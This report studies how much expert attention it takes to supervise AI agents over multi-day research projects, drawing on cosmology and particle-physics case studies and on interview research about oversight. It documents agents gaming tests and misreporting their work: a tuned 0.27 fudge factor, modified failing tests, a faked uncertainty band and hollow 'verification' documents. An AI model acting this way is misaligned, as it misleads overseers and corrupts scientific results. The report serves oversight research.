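# How much expert attention does safe supervision of long-running AI agents require?

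## What does supervising an agent that works for days involve?

An AI agent is an AI model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little or no human input between them. Its tools are mostly those of a programmer or scientist, such as a command line, a web browser and a queue on a computing cluster. Agents now take on *long-horizon tasks*, which take an agent, or would take a skilled person, many hours or days. *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends* (2026) describes one such project. Between 1 June and 30 October 2026, Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, wrote new code for galpy, a software library for galactic dynamics. The paper's one human author set the goals, constraints and acceptance criteria, reviewed the proposed changes and merged the code. The agent worked unsupervised for about two weeks in the summer.

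Someone has to judge whether the agent's work can be trusted, and that person often needs to know the subject. A *domain expert* has research-level knowledge of the subject the agent works on, as distinct from expertise in machine learning. *Expert attention* is the time the domain expert spends specifying, checking and correcting the agent's work. There is little evidence on how much of it a project needs, because few supervisors have published detailed records, and most of those records cover a single project.

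### Sessions and memory

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a project of several days exceeds that limit. The agent therefore works in *sessions*, each a single continuous run. A session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones except what the agent wrote to files. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers calling this the core challenge of long-running agents.

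*Agentic Systems for Calibrating Cosmological Simulations* (2026) includes the full prompt for such an agent. Each trial of the simulation goes to a new agent, which is instructed to read a lab notebook of past reasoning and then a table listing every earlier trial's parameters, fit to the target and computing hours.

In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (2026), Siddharth Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, describes using a similar arrangement to have Claude write a Boltzmann solver over a few days. The solver predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. One file held the plan and an accuracy target of 0.1%. Another logged progress, including which approaches had failed and why, because later sessions would otherwise try them again. Mishra-Sharma checked on the work now and then from a phone, for instance while waiting in line for coffee.

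These files are also most of what a supervisor sees. If a choice is missing from them, the next session has no trace of it, and the supervisor can recover it only from the full transcript. Transcripts do not always survive, and when Nguyen (2026) looked back at 57 sessions of supervised agent work in cosmology in *Physics Is All You Need?*, the transcripts were no longer on the disk.

### Oracle tests and silent errors

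If a small firm asks an agent to rewrite its old payroll program, the firm can check the result by running last year's working hours through both programs and comparing the payslips to the cent. This is an *oracle test*, an automatic comparison of the agent's output with a trusted reference result. Mishra-Sharma's reference was CLASS, an established Boltzmann solver, and the agent had instructions to test against it continuously. A good oracle lets an agent find and fix its own errors overnight with nobody watching, which is a large part of why multi-day runs are practical.

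But the test covers only the cases somebody put into it. If nobody at the firm took parental leave last year, the new program can get parental leave wrong and every payslip will still match. A *silent error* is a mistake that passes the available checks and looks plausible. Mishra-Sharma's agent risked such errors when it tested its code for a while at only one set of cosmological parameters.

Researchers who use agents daily have plenty of examples of silent errors. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 of them. One discovered by accident that the agent had set an experiment's sample limit to 20 instead of 2,000. Another lost a whole experiment to one incorrect if-statement, and noticed only because a domain expert could tell that the result was suspicious. A third had confirmed that the agent followed the agreed plan but later found an error in the implementation.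 Interviews can capture only the errors that somebody eventually found.

### Four kinds of oversight work

The best description of what supervisors do day to day comes from software development. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week. It sorts their supervision work into four kinds. The researchers acknowledge that these categories partly reflect their questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

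Some of the work comes before any task exists. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control, and it includes setting the agent's permissions, listing files it must never delete, and maintaining a file of standing instructions about the project. Some developers spent long hours on configuration, while one used the default mode and had "not messed around" with the settings.

In co-planning, the developer and the agent draft a plan for a particular task together. Developers broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test separately, argued with the agent about its design, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves to specify what they wanted. It is hard to know how much detail to include. Experienced people have requirements for security or maintainability that they don't write down, and an agent working from a thin plan fills the gaps with guesses that may be inconsistent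 across the project.

Real-time monitoring means watching the agent's actions and stated reasoning during the run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Hardly anyone did much of it, and people relied instead on rough cues such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong rarely recovered after a correction, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over.

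Post hoc review, or checking finished work, took up most of the conversation. Developers reviewed more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line that went into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. They also had to review the code again after each repair, since the agent might have changed other things. Under this load, developers took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed summaries, and assumed the agent was right in areas they did not know. One developer with a month's experience of the programming language Go reviewed every line of a feature, found that they "looked legit", and shipped it, so the feature got a time-consuming review but no expert attention.

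These developers mostly delegated small tasks, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect is why they could skip live monitoring. Developers have since begun to delegate larger ones. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users of its coding agent Codex gave it a task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. An hour is still much shorter than a week, so the interviews show what kinds of work supervision involves but are a poor guide to the share of each.

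Nobody can watch an agent continuously for several days, so the supervisor has to concentrate on the start of the run, the end, and any checkpoint reviews in between. A *checkpoint review* is a planned pause at which a person examines the work before the agent continues. Mishra-Sharma advises spending most of one's time on the instructions given at the start. To show how much there can be to review at the end, Suh and colleagues describe a researcher who returns in the morning to more than 120 papers, 12 hypotheses, 46 experiments and 166 reports. The agent had dropped four of six model families and adopted a scoring rule that threw out partially correct answers. These two decisions determine what the findings mean, but they are buried in the output. The scenario was made up for illustration, but all 12 of their interviewees described trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why.

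### What counts as safe

In this report, supervision is *safe* if it catches consequential errors, including faked results, before anyone relies on them or the agent takes an irreversible action. Consequential errors include a wrong number in a published table or a deleted database, but not a clumsy variable name.

Supervising a long-running agent is largely a matter of timing. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that people should review consequential and hard-to-reverse steps before the agent takes them, since consent recorded after a payment or message has gone out comes too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only 6 clearly described where the checkpoints are. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, so this is evidence about disclosure more than about practice.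 Still, a supervisor who chooses a system based on its public documentation will usually learn how to read the record of an agent's actions, but seldom how to stop an action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) stress in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. They describe approval fatigue, in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

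The errors fall into two groups that need different checks. In an honest mistake, the work is wrong, but the agent's account of what it did is accurate as far as it goes. For example, the agent may have misread a requirement, or nobody gave it the context it needed. In misconduct, the agent's output misrepresents the work, or the agent gets around a control. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) draw much the same distinction between accidental flaws and misaligned output, and they list faked tests, incomplete implementations and destructive actions under the second. "Honest mistake" and "misconduct" describe behaviour here, without implying a motive.

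A reviewer can use the agent's logs and summaries to help locate an honest mistake. After misconduct, those records are suspect, because agents can produce reports that conceal failures, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The reviewer then has to go back to the raw data or rerun the calculation. Some cases fall between a mistake and misconduct. For example, an agent that adjusts a number until the tests pass may have broken no written rule and hidden nothing.

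### Scalable oversight and the supply of experts

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI work that the supervisor could not fully check unaided, or could not check at the required volume. The first problem is better known. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is concerned with systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues think the second problem will arise much sooner, with reviewers given more work than they can check long before that work exceeds expert understanding. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. At that ratio, researchers who did nothing except read what agents had done would have about 19 minutes for each agent-hour,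 assuming every agent-hour needs reading. The proposed remedies include debate, in which agents argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank such methods for production agents, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production.

Experts do the checking that new supervision methods should eventually replace, and they are also needed to judge whether those methods work. In the "sandwiching" design that Bowman and colleagues adopted, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts only grade the outcome at the end. The first experiment reduced the need for experts by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. People who could question the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than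 they did unaided. A week of original research has no answer key, so testing the same design on long projects would use the expert hours it aims to save.

### Measuring expert attention

Hours are the most direct measure of expert attention and the default one in this report, but two projects with equal hours may have received quite different amounts of checking. Hours don't measure how closely the person was looking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI assistants at work, describes stretches in which users keep moving through a task while barely evaluating the output, and a timesheet would count those stretches as supervision. Hours also depend on the tools. In a controlled study reported in *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), a better display cut the time people needed to find key elements in agent records by 38%.

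The number of interventions is easier to extract from logs, and companies report it. OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful tasks in the range of four to eight human hours involved at least one intervention. A related unit is the *supervision event*, which records a problem in the agent's work and who or what resolved it. Neither measure includes the time supervisors spend reading the agent's work. A supervisor who intervenes three times may have read for fifty hours to find those problems. If a supervisor never intervenes, the agent may have made no mistakes, or the supervisor may not have checked. Bodkin and colleagues add that the intervention rate does not distinguish people who understand the work from people who only send it back when the output fails.

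How often people intervene also varies with their experience. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, summarised in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, new users let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. Yet the more experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. More interventions therefore need not mean a worse agent.

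When an AI system handles many similar cases, its supervisors can report the share that a person reviewed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes divisions of labour in which a domain expert sees only the borderline cases. This saves expert time if the difficult cases look difficult, but silent errors by definition do not, so the filter misses them. A single long project also does not divide neatly into cases, and someone who reviews 90% of the files can still miss a problem such as the sample limit of 20 if it is in the other 10%.

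The last measure, the *oversight share*, is the number of hours an expert spends supervising divided by the hours the same expert would need to do the task alone. If an expert spends 50 hours supervising a project that would have taken them 500 hours, the share is 10%. Unlike the other measures, the oversight share shows whether delegation saves expert time, but negligent supervision also produces a low share. The denominator is nearly always a guess, because nobody did the task without the agent. If the expert in the example would really have needed only 250 hours, the share would be 20%. The share can't be sensibly calculated for Mishra-Sharma, who lacked the expertise to write the solver alone in any reasonable time.

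## What did a physicist have to correct over 57 agent sessions?

In the spring of 2026 Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as it wrote CLAX-PT, which extends the Boltzmann solver to predict how galaxies cluster. Nguyen was a specialist, whereas Mishra-Sharma had supervised the original solver from outside the field. The project took 12 working days and 57 sessions and produced about 2,100 lines of code. Nguyen documented 15 supervision events and judged who had resolved each one, so we can examine what each correction required.

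### What the code calculates

Cosmologists describe how galaxies cluster with a power spectrum, $P(k)$, which gives the strength of the clustering at each scale. A larger wavenumber $k$ means a smaller scale. Sound waves in the early universe made pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to be about 500 million light years apart. This effect appears in the power spectrum as a series of small wiggles, called baryon acoustic oscillations (BAO). Physicists can calculate the favored distance, so they can use the wiggles to measure the expansion of the universe.

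Since then, large-scale flows have carried galaxies away from their starting points, which blurs the preferred distance and damps the wiggles. Kobayashi and Akitsu explain in *Fast and accurate differentiable code of the galaxy power spectrum* (2026) that a calculation that only adds corrections order by order gets this damping wrong. Codes of this kind therefore treat it in a separate step. Mistakes of even 1% in such effects can bias what cosmologists infer about the universe.

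Measured clustering also depends on direction. Astronomers work out a galaxy's distance from its redshift, but the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us also changes the redshift. This distorts maps of galaxies along the line of sight but not across it. Codes therefore report the clustering averaged over all directions (the monopole) and two measures of how it varies with angle (the quadrupole and hexadecapole). CLAX-PT returns nine spectra. Three are real-space spectra, which leave out the distortion, and the other six are these three multipoles for matter and for galaxies.

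The established program CLASS-PT already computes all of this, and it supplied the reference numbers for the oracle tests. CLAX-PT does the same calculation in JAX, a programming library that also computes the derivatives of every output. At the standard cosmological parameters, the finished code matches CLASS-PT to within 0.9%, except for the hexadecapole, where the largest error is 1.43%.

### The rules set beforehand

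The physicist wrote the supervision rules before the agent wrote any code, adapting them from Anthropic's C compiler project. Tests came first, so the agent always had the numbers a function should produce. Each new session could read a changelog of what earlier sessions had tried. Tests printed at most 10 lines on success and 20 on failure, because long printouts would have filled the agent's context window. When a bug had several plausible causes, the physicist started parallel sessions to pursue them separately.

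Two further rules concerned the physics. The first was "no fudge factors". Even a test that failed by 0.2% meant there was a real bug to find, and the physicist would reject any multiplier tuned to make the test pass. The second was to compare the codes at several sets of cosmological parameters, so that the agent could not settle on a solution that worked only at the standard set.

Most of the bugs were routine under these rules. For example, the agent stored a matrix by rows where the reference stored it by columns, and spaced a grid linearly where it needed logarithmic spacing. The test showed a clear numerical discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate results with CLASS-PT to find where they first differed. The physicist sped up two of the fixes by noticing that a result had the wrong overall size, an error that comparing the shapes of curves doesn't reveal. After 24 sessions,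 all three real-space spectra were accurate to better than 1%.

### Thirty-three sessions in the wrong design

From session 24 to session 56, the six multipoles were far from passing. Their errors ranged from 8% to 86% and changed erratically as the agent adjusted one term or another.

The trouble came from a choice the agent made at the start. CLASS-PT has two code paths for this calculation, and the agent had found and mapped both without being told to. The simpler path damps the wiggles equally in every direction. The more complex path lets the damping vary with direction and also corrects for geometric distortions that the agent's tests did not involve. The agent picked the simpler path, which Nguyen considers a reasonable choice given those tests.

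A little mathematics shows why no amount of tuning could rescue it. Let $\mu$ be the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, so that $\mu = 1$ means along it and $\mu = 0$ means across it. Each multipole is an average over angles, weighted by a Legendre polynomial $L_\ell$:

$$P_\ell(k) = \frac{2\ell+1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} P(k,\mu)\,L_\ell(\mu)\,d\mu$$

If the damping depends only on $k$, it factors out of the integral, leaving a polynomial in $\mu$ that one can integrate in advance. For the leading term of the matter spectrum, for example, the polynomial is $(1+f\mu^2)^2$, where $f$ is the growth rate of cosmic structure, and its average over all directions is $1 + 2f/3 + f^2/5$. The agent's code consisted of tables of such precomputed results.

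In fact the wiggles carry a damping factor $e^{-k^2\Sigma_{\rm tot}^2(\mu)}$, with

$$\Sigma_{\rm tot}^2(\mu) = \left[1+f(2+f)\mu^2\right]\sigma_v^2 + f^2\mu^2(\mu^2-1)\,\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$$

Here $\sigma_v^2$ measures how far the large-scale flows have displaced matter, and $\sigma_{\rm BAO}^2$ is an extra term caused only by the line-of-sight distortion. The formula reduces to $\sigma_v^2$ across the line of sight and to $(1+f)^2\sigma_v^2$ along it. Since $f$ is roughly 0.7 at the redshift of Nguyen's accuracy comparison, the exponent is nearly three times as large along the line of sight as across it. Because the exponential now depends on $\mu$, it has to stay inside the integral, and no finite table of precomputed polynomials reproduces it exactly. Kobayashi and Akitsu use the same formula in their code, with different symbols.

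The agent worked methodically within its design. It adjusted coefficients, added angular terms, changed the integration rule and compared matrices with the reference element by element. Each fix improved one multipole and made another worse. Because the changelog kept it from repeating attempts, the record looked like steady progress through a list of possibilities.

The physicist tried a general prompt that contained no physics. It told the agent that the architecture might be the wrong frame and asked it to reconsider whether its matrices could represent the target physics at all. The agent reaffirmed its design and went back to tuning coefficients. The physicist got it to change course by supplying a fact about cosmology, that the damping depends on direction. The physicist also proposed a new design, which calculates the full $P(k,\mu)$ at chosen angles and then takes the weighted average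 numerically. The agent recognised that the path it had passed over was the relevant one, and implemented the redesign in a single session. Four of the six multipoles then passed at better than 1%, and the errors in the two quadrupoles fell to between 1% and 2%.

Specific help also worked better than vague help in another cosmology project. *spectroxide* (2026) describes a program that Claude Code wrote, under the direction of physicists, to compute distortions in the spectrum of the cosmic microwave background. Debugging went well when the physicists could tell the agent that a particular ratio should be 1.4 and not 0.66, but stalled when they could say only that the spectrum didn't look right.

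Still, it is unclear how much physics the CLAX-PT agent needed to be told. Nguyen never tried a bare pointer, such as "use the other code path", and acknowledges that this limits what the case can show. If a pointer would have been enough, anyone who knew that two paths existed could have given it. Parallel sessions were already part of the working method, so one of them could have routinely tried the second path. Nguyen suggests controlled trials on stuck agents to compare a general prompt, a physics concept without a pointer, and a pointer without physics.

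Nguyen groups this failure with those that evaded the oracle tests, but it fits badly there because the tests showed errors of up to 86% for 33 sessions. The results didn't show the cause, but anyone reading them could tell that the code wasn't finished. The wrong design therefore wasted a lot of agent time, but the risk of someone relying on a wrong result arose only later, when all the tests passed.

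### The number 0.27

After the redesign, two quadrupoles were still off by 1% to 2% near the scale of the wiggles. The agent traced the error to the tree-level spectrum, which is the part of the calculation before loop corrections:

$$P_{\rm tree}(k) = P_{\rm nw}(k) + e^{-\Sigma^2k^2}\left(1+\Sigma^2k^2\right)P_{\rm w}(k)$$

$P_{\rm w}$ is the wiggly part of the spectrum and $P_{\rm nw}$ is the smooth remainder. The loop corrections already contain the first-order term of the damping, so the bracket cancels that term from the exponential to avoid counting it twice. The derivation fixes the size of the bracket, so nothing in it can be adjusted.

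The agent adjusted the correction anyway, multiplying it by a number $\alpha$. It searched values from 0 to 1 and found that $\alpha = 0.27$ brought the largest error across all nine spectra below 1%. It committed this patch with every test passing.

The written instructions had prohibited fudge factors from the start. The agent did not flag a violation, because it presented $\alpha$ as a free parameter inside an existing formula. This was somewhat plausible, since this branch of cosmology has many legitimate free parameters. Kobayashi and Akitsu's description of how galaxies trace matter, for example, begins with eight coefficients that the theory cannot predict. Each of those represents an identifiable physical effect, but 0.27 does not, and applying the rule requires knowing the difference. The patch therefore falls between an honest mistake and misconduct.

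Nguyen gives two explanations of how the problem with $\alpha$ was caught. In the narrative, the physicist asked what $\alpha$ corresponded to in the derivation, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that $\alpha$ had no derivation and appeared nowhere in the reference code. In the discussion of lessons, Nguyen credits a boundary-value probe, which means setting a tuned number to an extreme value and rerunning the tests. With $\alpha = 0$, the errors in the real-space spectra rose above 1%.

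The physicist then pointed out that the tree-level spectrum should have the same direction-dependent damping as the rest of the new design. The agent had carried over the direction-independent form from the simpler path. Moving the tree-level calculation inside the existing loop over angles took three lines of code, and all nine spectra then passed without a tuned number. The patch had been in place for 50 minutes. Kobayashi and Akitsu's published formula has the same structure, with direction-dependent damping and the bracket at full strength, equivalent to $\alpha = 1$.

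Nguyen recommends running the probe automatically before every commit, but its result at $\alpha = 0$ was ambiguous by itself. The term that $\alpha$ multiplied is real physics, so removing it ought to spoil the agreement, just as setting the growth rate $f$ to zero would. The probe identifies the numbers that the tests depend on, but somebody still has to ask where each number comes from, as happened here with the question about the derivation. Most likely 0.27 was a compromise between the real-space spectra, which needed something close to the full correction, and the quadrupoles, which, with the wrong damping, fitted better with less of it.

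A related check would have missed the patch. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) recommends "falsification tests", in which one deliberately breaks the code, for instance by flipping a "less than" sign, and confirms that some test then fails. This is a good way to find tests that check nothing. But if someone had changed 0.27 to zero in CLAX-PT, the tests would have failed, so the test suite would have seemed sound.

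Tests at several sets of parameters did not catch the patch either. In the abstract, Nguyen lists them among three practices that were critical for catching what the oracle tests missed, but the body of the paper says they were active from the beginning and were not what exposed 0.27. This is puzzling, since Nguyen also says that the patch would give wrong predictions at any other cosmology. Perhaps nobody ran the wider tests during those 50 minutes, or perhaps the errors elsewhere were too small for the tests to detect. Nguyen does not report how large the errors were at other parameters, so we don't know whether these tests could have caught the patch.

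*spectroxide* reports a similar invention. Its program loses a little energy at each time step and has to put it back. Claude added it back in a shape with no physical basis, which biased one of the main outputs over hundreds of steps. This was one of five physics bugs that passed the full test suite until the physicists noticed them. When they questioned a wrong result, Claude tended to defend it plausibly and gave way only after they insisted on an independent check. Nguyen's agent conceded at once, perhaps because it could look up whether the number appeared in the reference code.

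### Counting the events

Nguyen reports that the agent resolved 10 of the 15 events on its own. The physicist sped up the resolution of two more, and the other three needed the physicist's judgement. The rows of the appendix table do not quite add up to these totals.

| Way of counting | Agent alone | Physicist sped it up | Needed the physicist | Change to a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
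| Main text | 10 | 2 | 3 | – | 15 |
| Summary in the appendix | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Appendix rows as labelled | 11 | 2 | 2 | – | 15 |
| Recount by separate code defect | 9 | 2 | 2 | – | 13 |

Eleven rows are labeled "autonomous". In one, the agent introduced the 0.27 patch without help, but the patch created a problem and solved none. In another, the agent changed a test. The hexadecapole passes through zero, where even a tiny error is enormous in relative terms, so the agent began dividing the error by the spectrum's largest value instead. That is sensible, but it also changes the standard by which the supervisor judges the agent's work, and *spectroxide* mentions that Claude tended to modify failing tests to fit the code. A supervisor would want to see every change to a test.

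In the appendix summary, Nguyen counts the test change separately and again gets ten autonomous events, but these ten include the patch. In the main text, Nguyen counts three events for the physicist by separating the rejection of 0.27 from the discovery of the right formula, two events that share one row in the table.

The two accounts also differ on which fixes the physicist accelerated. Both include correcting a wrong power of $k$ in the $b_4$ term. The main text's other fix is removing a spurious factor of $h^3$ (a matter of units), which the table classes as autonomous. The table instead includes correcting wrong coefficients in the terms that absorb small-scale physics. Nguyen had the table reconstructed a second time from the same development log, and the two versions differed on both rows marked as accelerated.

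The last line of the table is a recount that leaves out the test change and treats the patch and its removal as one defect. By this count, the agent fixed 9 of 13 defects alone, or 69%, compared with 67% in the headline. If the physicist helped with all three disputed fixes, the figure falls to 8 of 13, or 62%. The qualitative pattern holds in both cases, as Nguyen expects for any total from 13 to 15 events.

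The "about two thirds" figure still holds, but it is a poor guide to how much supervision the project needed. One of the 13 defects took 33 of the 57 sessions. Another took less than an hour, but it was the only one that no test caught. An agent that fixed 12 of the 13 defects but left the 0.27 patch in place would have scored higher, yet its software would have been less trustworthy.

The labels are also uncertain. Nguyen has published the code, the development log, the session-by-session classification and the commit history. But the log records what changed and not who proposed it, so the attribution rests on Nguyen's memory, checked against the agent's review of its own session logs. Nguyen marks only two rows as high confidence, the introduction and the rejection of the patch. The redesign's label has some outside support, because the day before the redesign went into the code, Nguyen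 had asked a different AI system, in a separate session, to split the same calculation over angles.

Barnes argues for a "supervision log" that records every change to a file with a timestamp, whoever or whatever made it. Such a log would have established the order of events, but the conversation would still be needed to tell whose idea each change was.

### What an escalation rule would have saved

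Because of the stalled sessions, Nguyen adopted a stall rule under which a person reviews the work if about 5 to 10 sessions pass without steady improvement in the target measure. Counting from session 24, that review would have come between sessions 28 and 33, saving 23 to 28 of the project's 57 sessions (40% to 49%). Nguyen's own estimate is that the rule would have caught the problem at session 30 instead of 56, saving 26 sessions.

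The saving would have been about three days. Nguyen dates the last early fix to 4 April and the redesign to 8 April, which implies roughly eight sessions a day, so 5 to 10 sessions is about a day's work. The session numbers are probably approximate, because a stall that ended at session 56 would leave only one session for the redesign, the patch, its replacement and several smaller fixes.

These figures assume, perhaps optimistically, that the physicist would have made the right diagnosis as soon as the rule called for a review. The physicist did look at the problem during the stall and sent the general prompt, which achieved nothing. If the review at session 30 had produced only that prompt, the agent would have continued tuning.

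The saving is also in agent sessions, not expert hours. The physicist was deliberately hands-off and intervened only after several sessions without progress, so the stalled sessions may have taken little of the physicist's time. The rule would bring the expert in earlier, sometimes when the agent would have recovered by itself. One recorded stall is too few to estimate how often that would happen.

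The rule also doesn't help with a problem like the 0.27 patch, because it applies when progress stalls, and the patch looked like the best progress in days.

The rule works best with a measure that is hard to misread. For the software library in *galpy with differentiable, accelerated backends*, the agent kept a list of every test that still failed, regenerated from actual test results. The list shrank from 392 entries to 140 during the agent's two unsupervised weeks. A supervisor could have spotted a stall from the length of the list. CLAX-PT's errors, by contrast, went up and down in six spectra at once, which made it easier to believe the next adjustment would help.

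### Procedure or knowledge?

Nguyen concludes that the design of the supervision procedure, not the capability of the model, mainly determined whether the output could be trusted. The project cannot establish this, because it used one procedure and one family of models, with no comparison run.

The details of this case are better evidence for the value of domain knowledge than for the value of procedure. The changelog stopped the agent from repeating itself but did not get it to abandon the wrong design. The agent followed the wording of the rule on fudge factors but missed its purpose. The tests at several parameter points did not expose the patch, and the general prompt to reconsider had no effect. On both of the hard problems, progress came from somebody who knew what the physics should look like.

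Nguyen's position has some merit, though. The rule presumably prompted the physicist to look for unexplained numbers. The decisive question can also become a procedure. Nguyen proposes a mandatory checkpoint at which the supervisor asks the agent whether each tuned number corresponds to anything in the reference theory. A supervisor doesn't need to know cosmology to ask whether a number appears in CLASS-PT, and the answer would have exposed 0.27. In a project without a reference code, judging the answer would again take an expert.

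In the galpy project, an expert had to catch one problem only once because the objection became an automatic check. An early version of one module passed its tests by silently handing the calculation back to the old numerical library. The numbers were right, but the new code had not computed them, so the supervisor rejected the work in review. The project later ran the tests with an instrument that recorded every such hand-off. It found 220 tests that relied on the old library for calculations the new code should have done, and the agent then moved those calculations into the new code.

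Nguyen also doubts that larger models alone would fix what went wrong. Researchers could test this by giving a newer model the code as it stood at session 24, along with the changelog, and seeing whether it questions the design. The published commit history should make that feasible.

Other limits are harder to fix. The study covers one project, and the supervisor is also its author. The physicist stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so there were few chances to see the physicist make a mistake. Nguyen reports no such case and calls this selection bias.

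The record also contains little information about cost. Nguyen could not recover the computing bill because the session transcripts were gone. The *spectroxide* team lost its transcripts because Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default. The galpy transcripts survived, and they show that the supervisor sent about 2,500 messages over five months, including some 57,000 words of the supervisor's own text. The agent's work would have cost about $31,000 at list prices.

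Nguyen did not record expert hours, unlike the professor who spent 50 to 60 hours supervising a two-week calculation. Twelve eight-hour working days would cap the physicist's time at 96 hours, and the hands-off approach suggests the real figure was much lower. Nguyen also does not estimate how long the job would have taken without an agent, so the oversight time for CLAX-PT cannot be expressed as a share of that total.

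## What did 50 to 60 hours of a professor's oversight catch?

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025, and the paper came out in early January. His account, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), lists 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts and an estimated 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. Sixty hours is about four seconds per message, so most of the messages must have been automatic traffic between the model and its tools. It also averages about half an hour per draft.

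Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit a file or paste in his own calculations, though he could paste in work by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 if that also came from text prompts. He had first asked all the frontier models to write the whole paper from a single prompt, and they all failed. So he set out to coach one of them through the kind of project he gives second-year graduate students, with established methods and a clear end point. He was confident he could do the calculation himself.

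### The calculation

When an electron and a positron annihilate in a collider, the debris often comes out in narrow sprays of particles called jets. The C-parameter is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the shape of the debris. It is 0 for two back-to-back jets and 1 when the particles fly out equally in all directions. The definition uses three numbers, $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, which add up to 1 and measure how the momentum divides among three perpendicular axes:

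$$C = 3(\lambda_1\lambda_2 + \lambda_2\lambda_3 + \lambda_3\lambda_1)$$

If only three particles come out, conservation of momentum forces them into a plane. Then $\lambda_3 = 0$ and $C = 3\lambda_1\lambda_2$, which cannot exceed 3/4. An event above 3/4 needs a fourth particle and some momentum out of the plane. In the simplest approximation, the predicted distribution therefore drops abruptly to zero at 3/4. The next approximation is worse because it goes to infinity just above 3/4. The physicists Catani and Webber analysed this "Sudakov shoulder" in 1997.

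The cure is resummation, which means adding up the largest terms at every order of the approximation. Schwartz and two colleagues had already done this for two related measures of shape, thrust and heavy jet mass. Their method rests on a factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that can be worked out separately:

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dC} \sim H \otimes J_q \otimes J_{\bar q} \otimes J_g \otimes S$$

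The hard function $H$ describes the production of a quark, an antiquark and a gluon. Each of the three then becomes a jet with its own jet function $J$, and the soft function $S$ covers low-energy radiation. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for a kind of multiplication that adds up the contributions to $C$.

### A finished-looking draft

Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed a plan. Schwartz had them merge the best ideas, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. It wrote up each task in its own file and each stage in a summary. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours and needed supervision. Claude said it was ready for the second stage after completing only 7 of the first stage's 14 tasks, and it later tried to merge two tasks into one.

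After three days Claude had finished 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. It had also got an old simulation program called EVENT2 running, and after some trouble with factors of two, the simulated events agreed with the theory. By 22 December the draft was about 70 pages long and looked professional, but Schwartz had not yet read it carefully.

### Adjusted numbers and empty checks

When Schwartz questioned a term containing $\ln 3$, Claude admitted that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters throughout to make the plots match, much as Nguyen's agent did with 0.27. Most of the underlying mistakes were minor, and Claude could fix them. After a couple more days, Claude found no more errors when Schwartz asked it to double-check.

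Claude then produced a plot whose uncertainty band was largely fake. Predictions of this kind depend slightly on the energy scales used to evaluate the hard, jet and soft functions. Physicists vary those scales and use the spread of results to estimate what the approximation leaves out. Schwartz had asked for all three variations. Claude decided that the hard variations were too large and dropped them, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. This is misconduct in the sense used earlier, because the plot misrepresented how Claude had made it.

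*Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026) contains the corrected version. Its band covers a grid of up to 495 combinations of settings, including the hard scale, and is about ±15–20% near the shoulder. The text also reports a small remaining jump in the curve at 3/4. Schwartz notes that the corrected plot looks similar to the fake one. Even an expert could not have told them apart by looking, so the reviewer had to ask how Claude had computed the band.

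Claude's reports of its own checks were no more reliable. When asked to confirm that the formulas reduced to known results, it kept writing "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, it replaced a complicated formula with the known answer multiplied by a correction factor. Setting the factor to 1 then gave the known answer, as it would have whether or not the original formula was correct. This took hours of debugging to discover. Schwartz added a rule to the standing instructions that Claude must either show a calculation or say "I don't know", but found that such rules help only a little.

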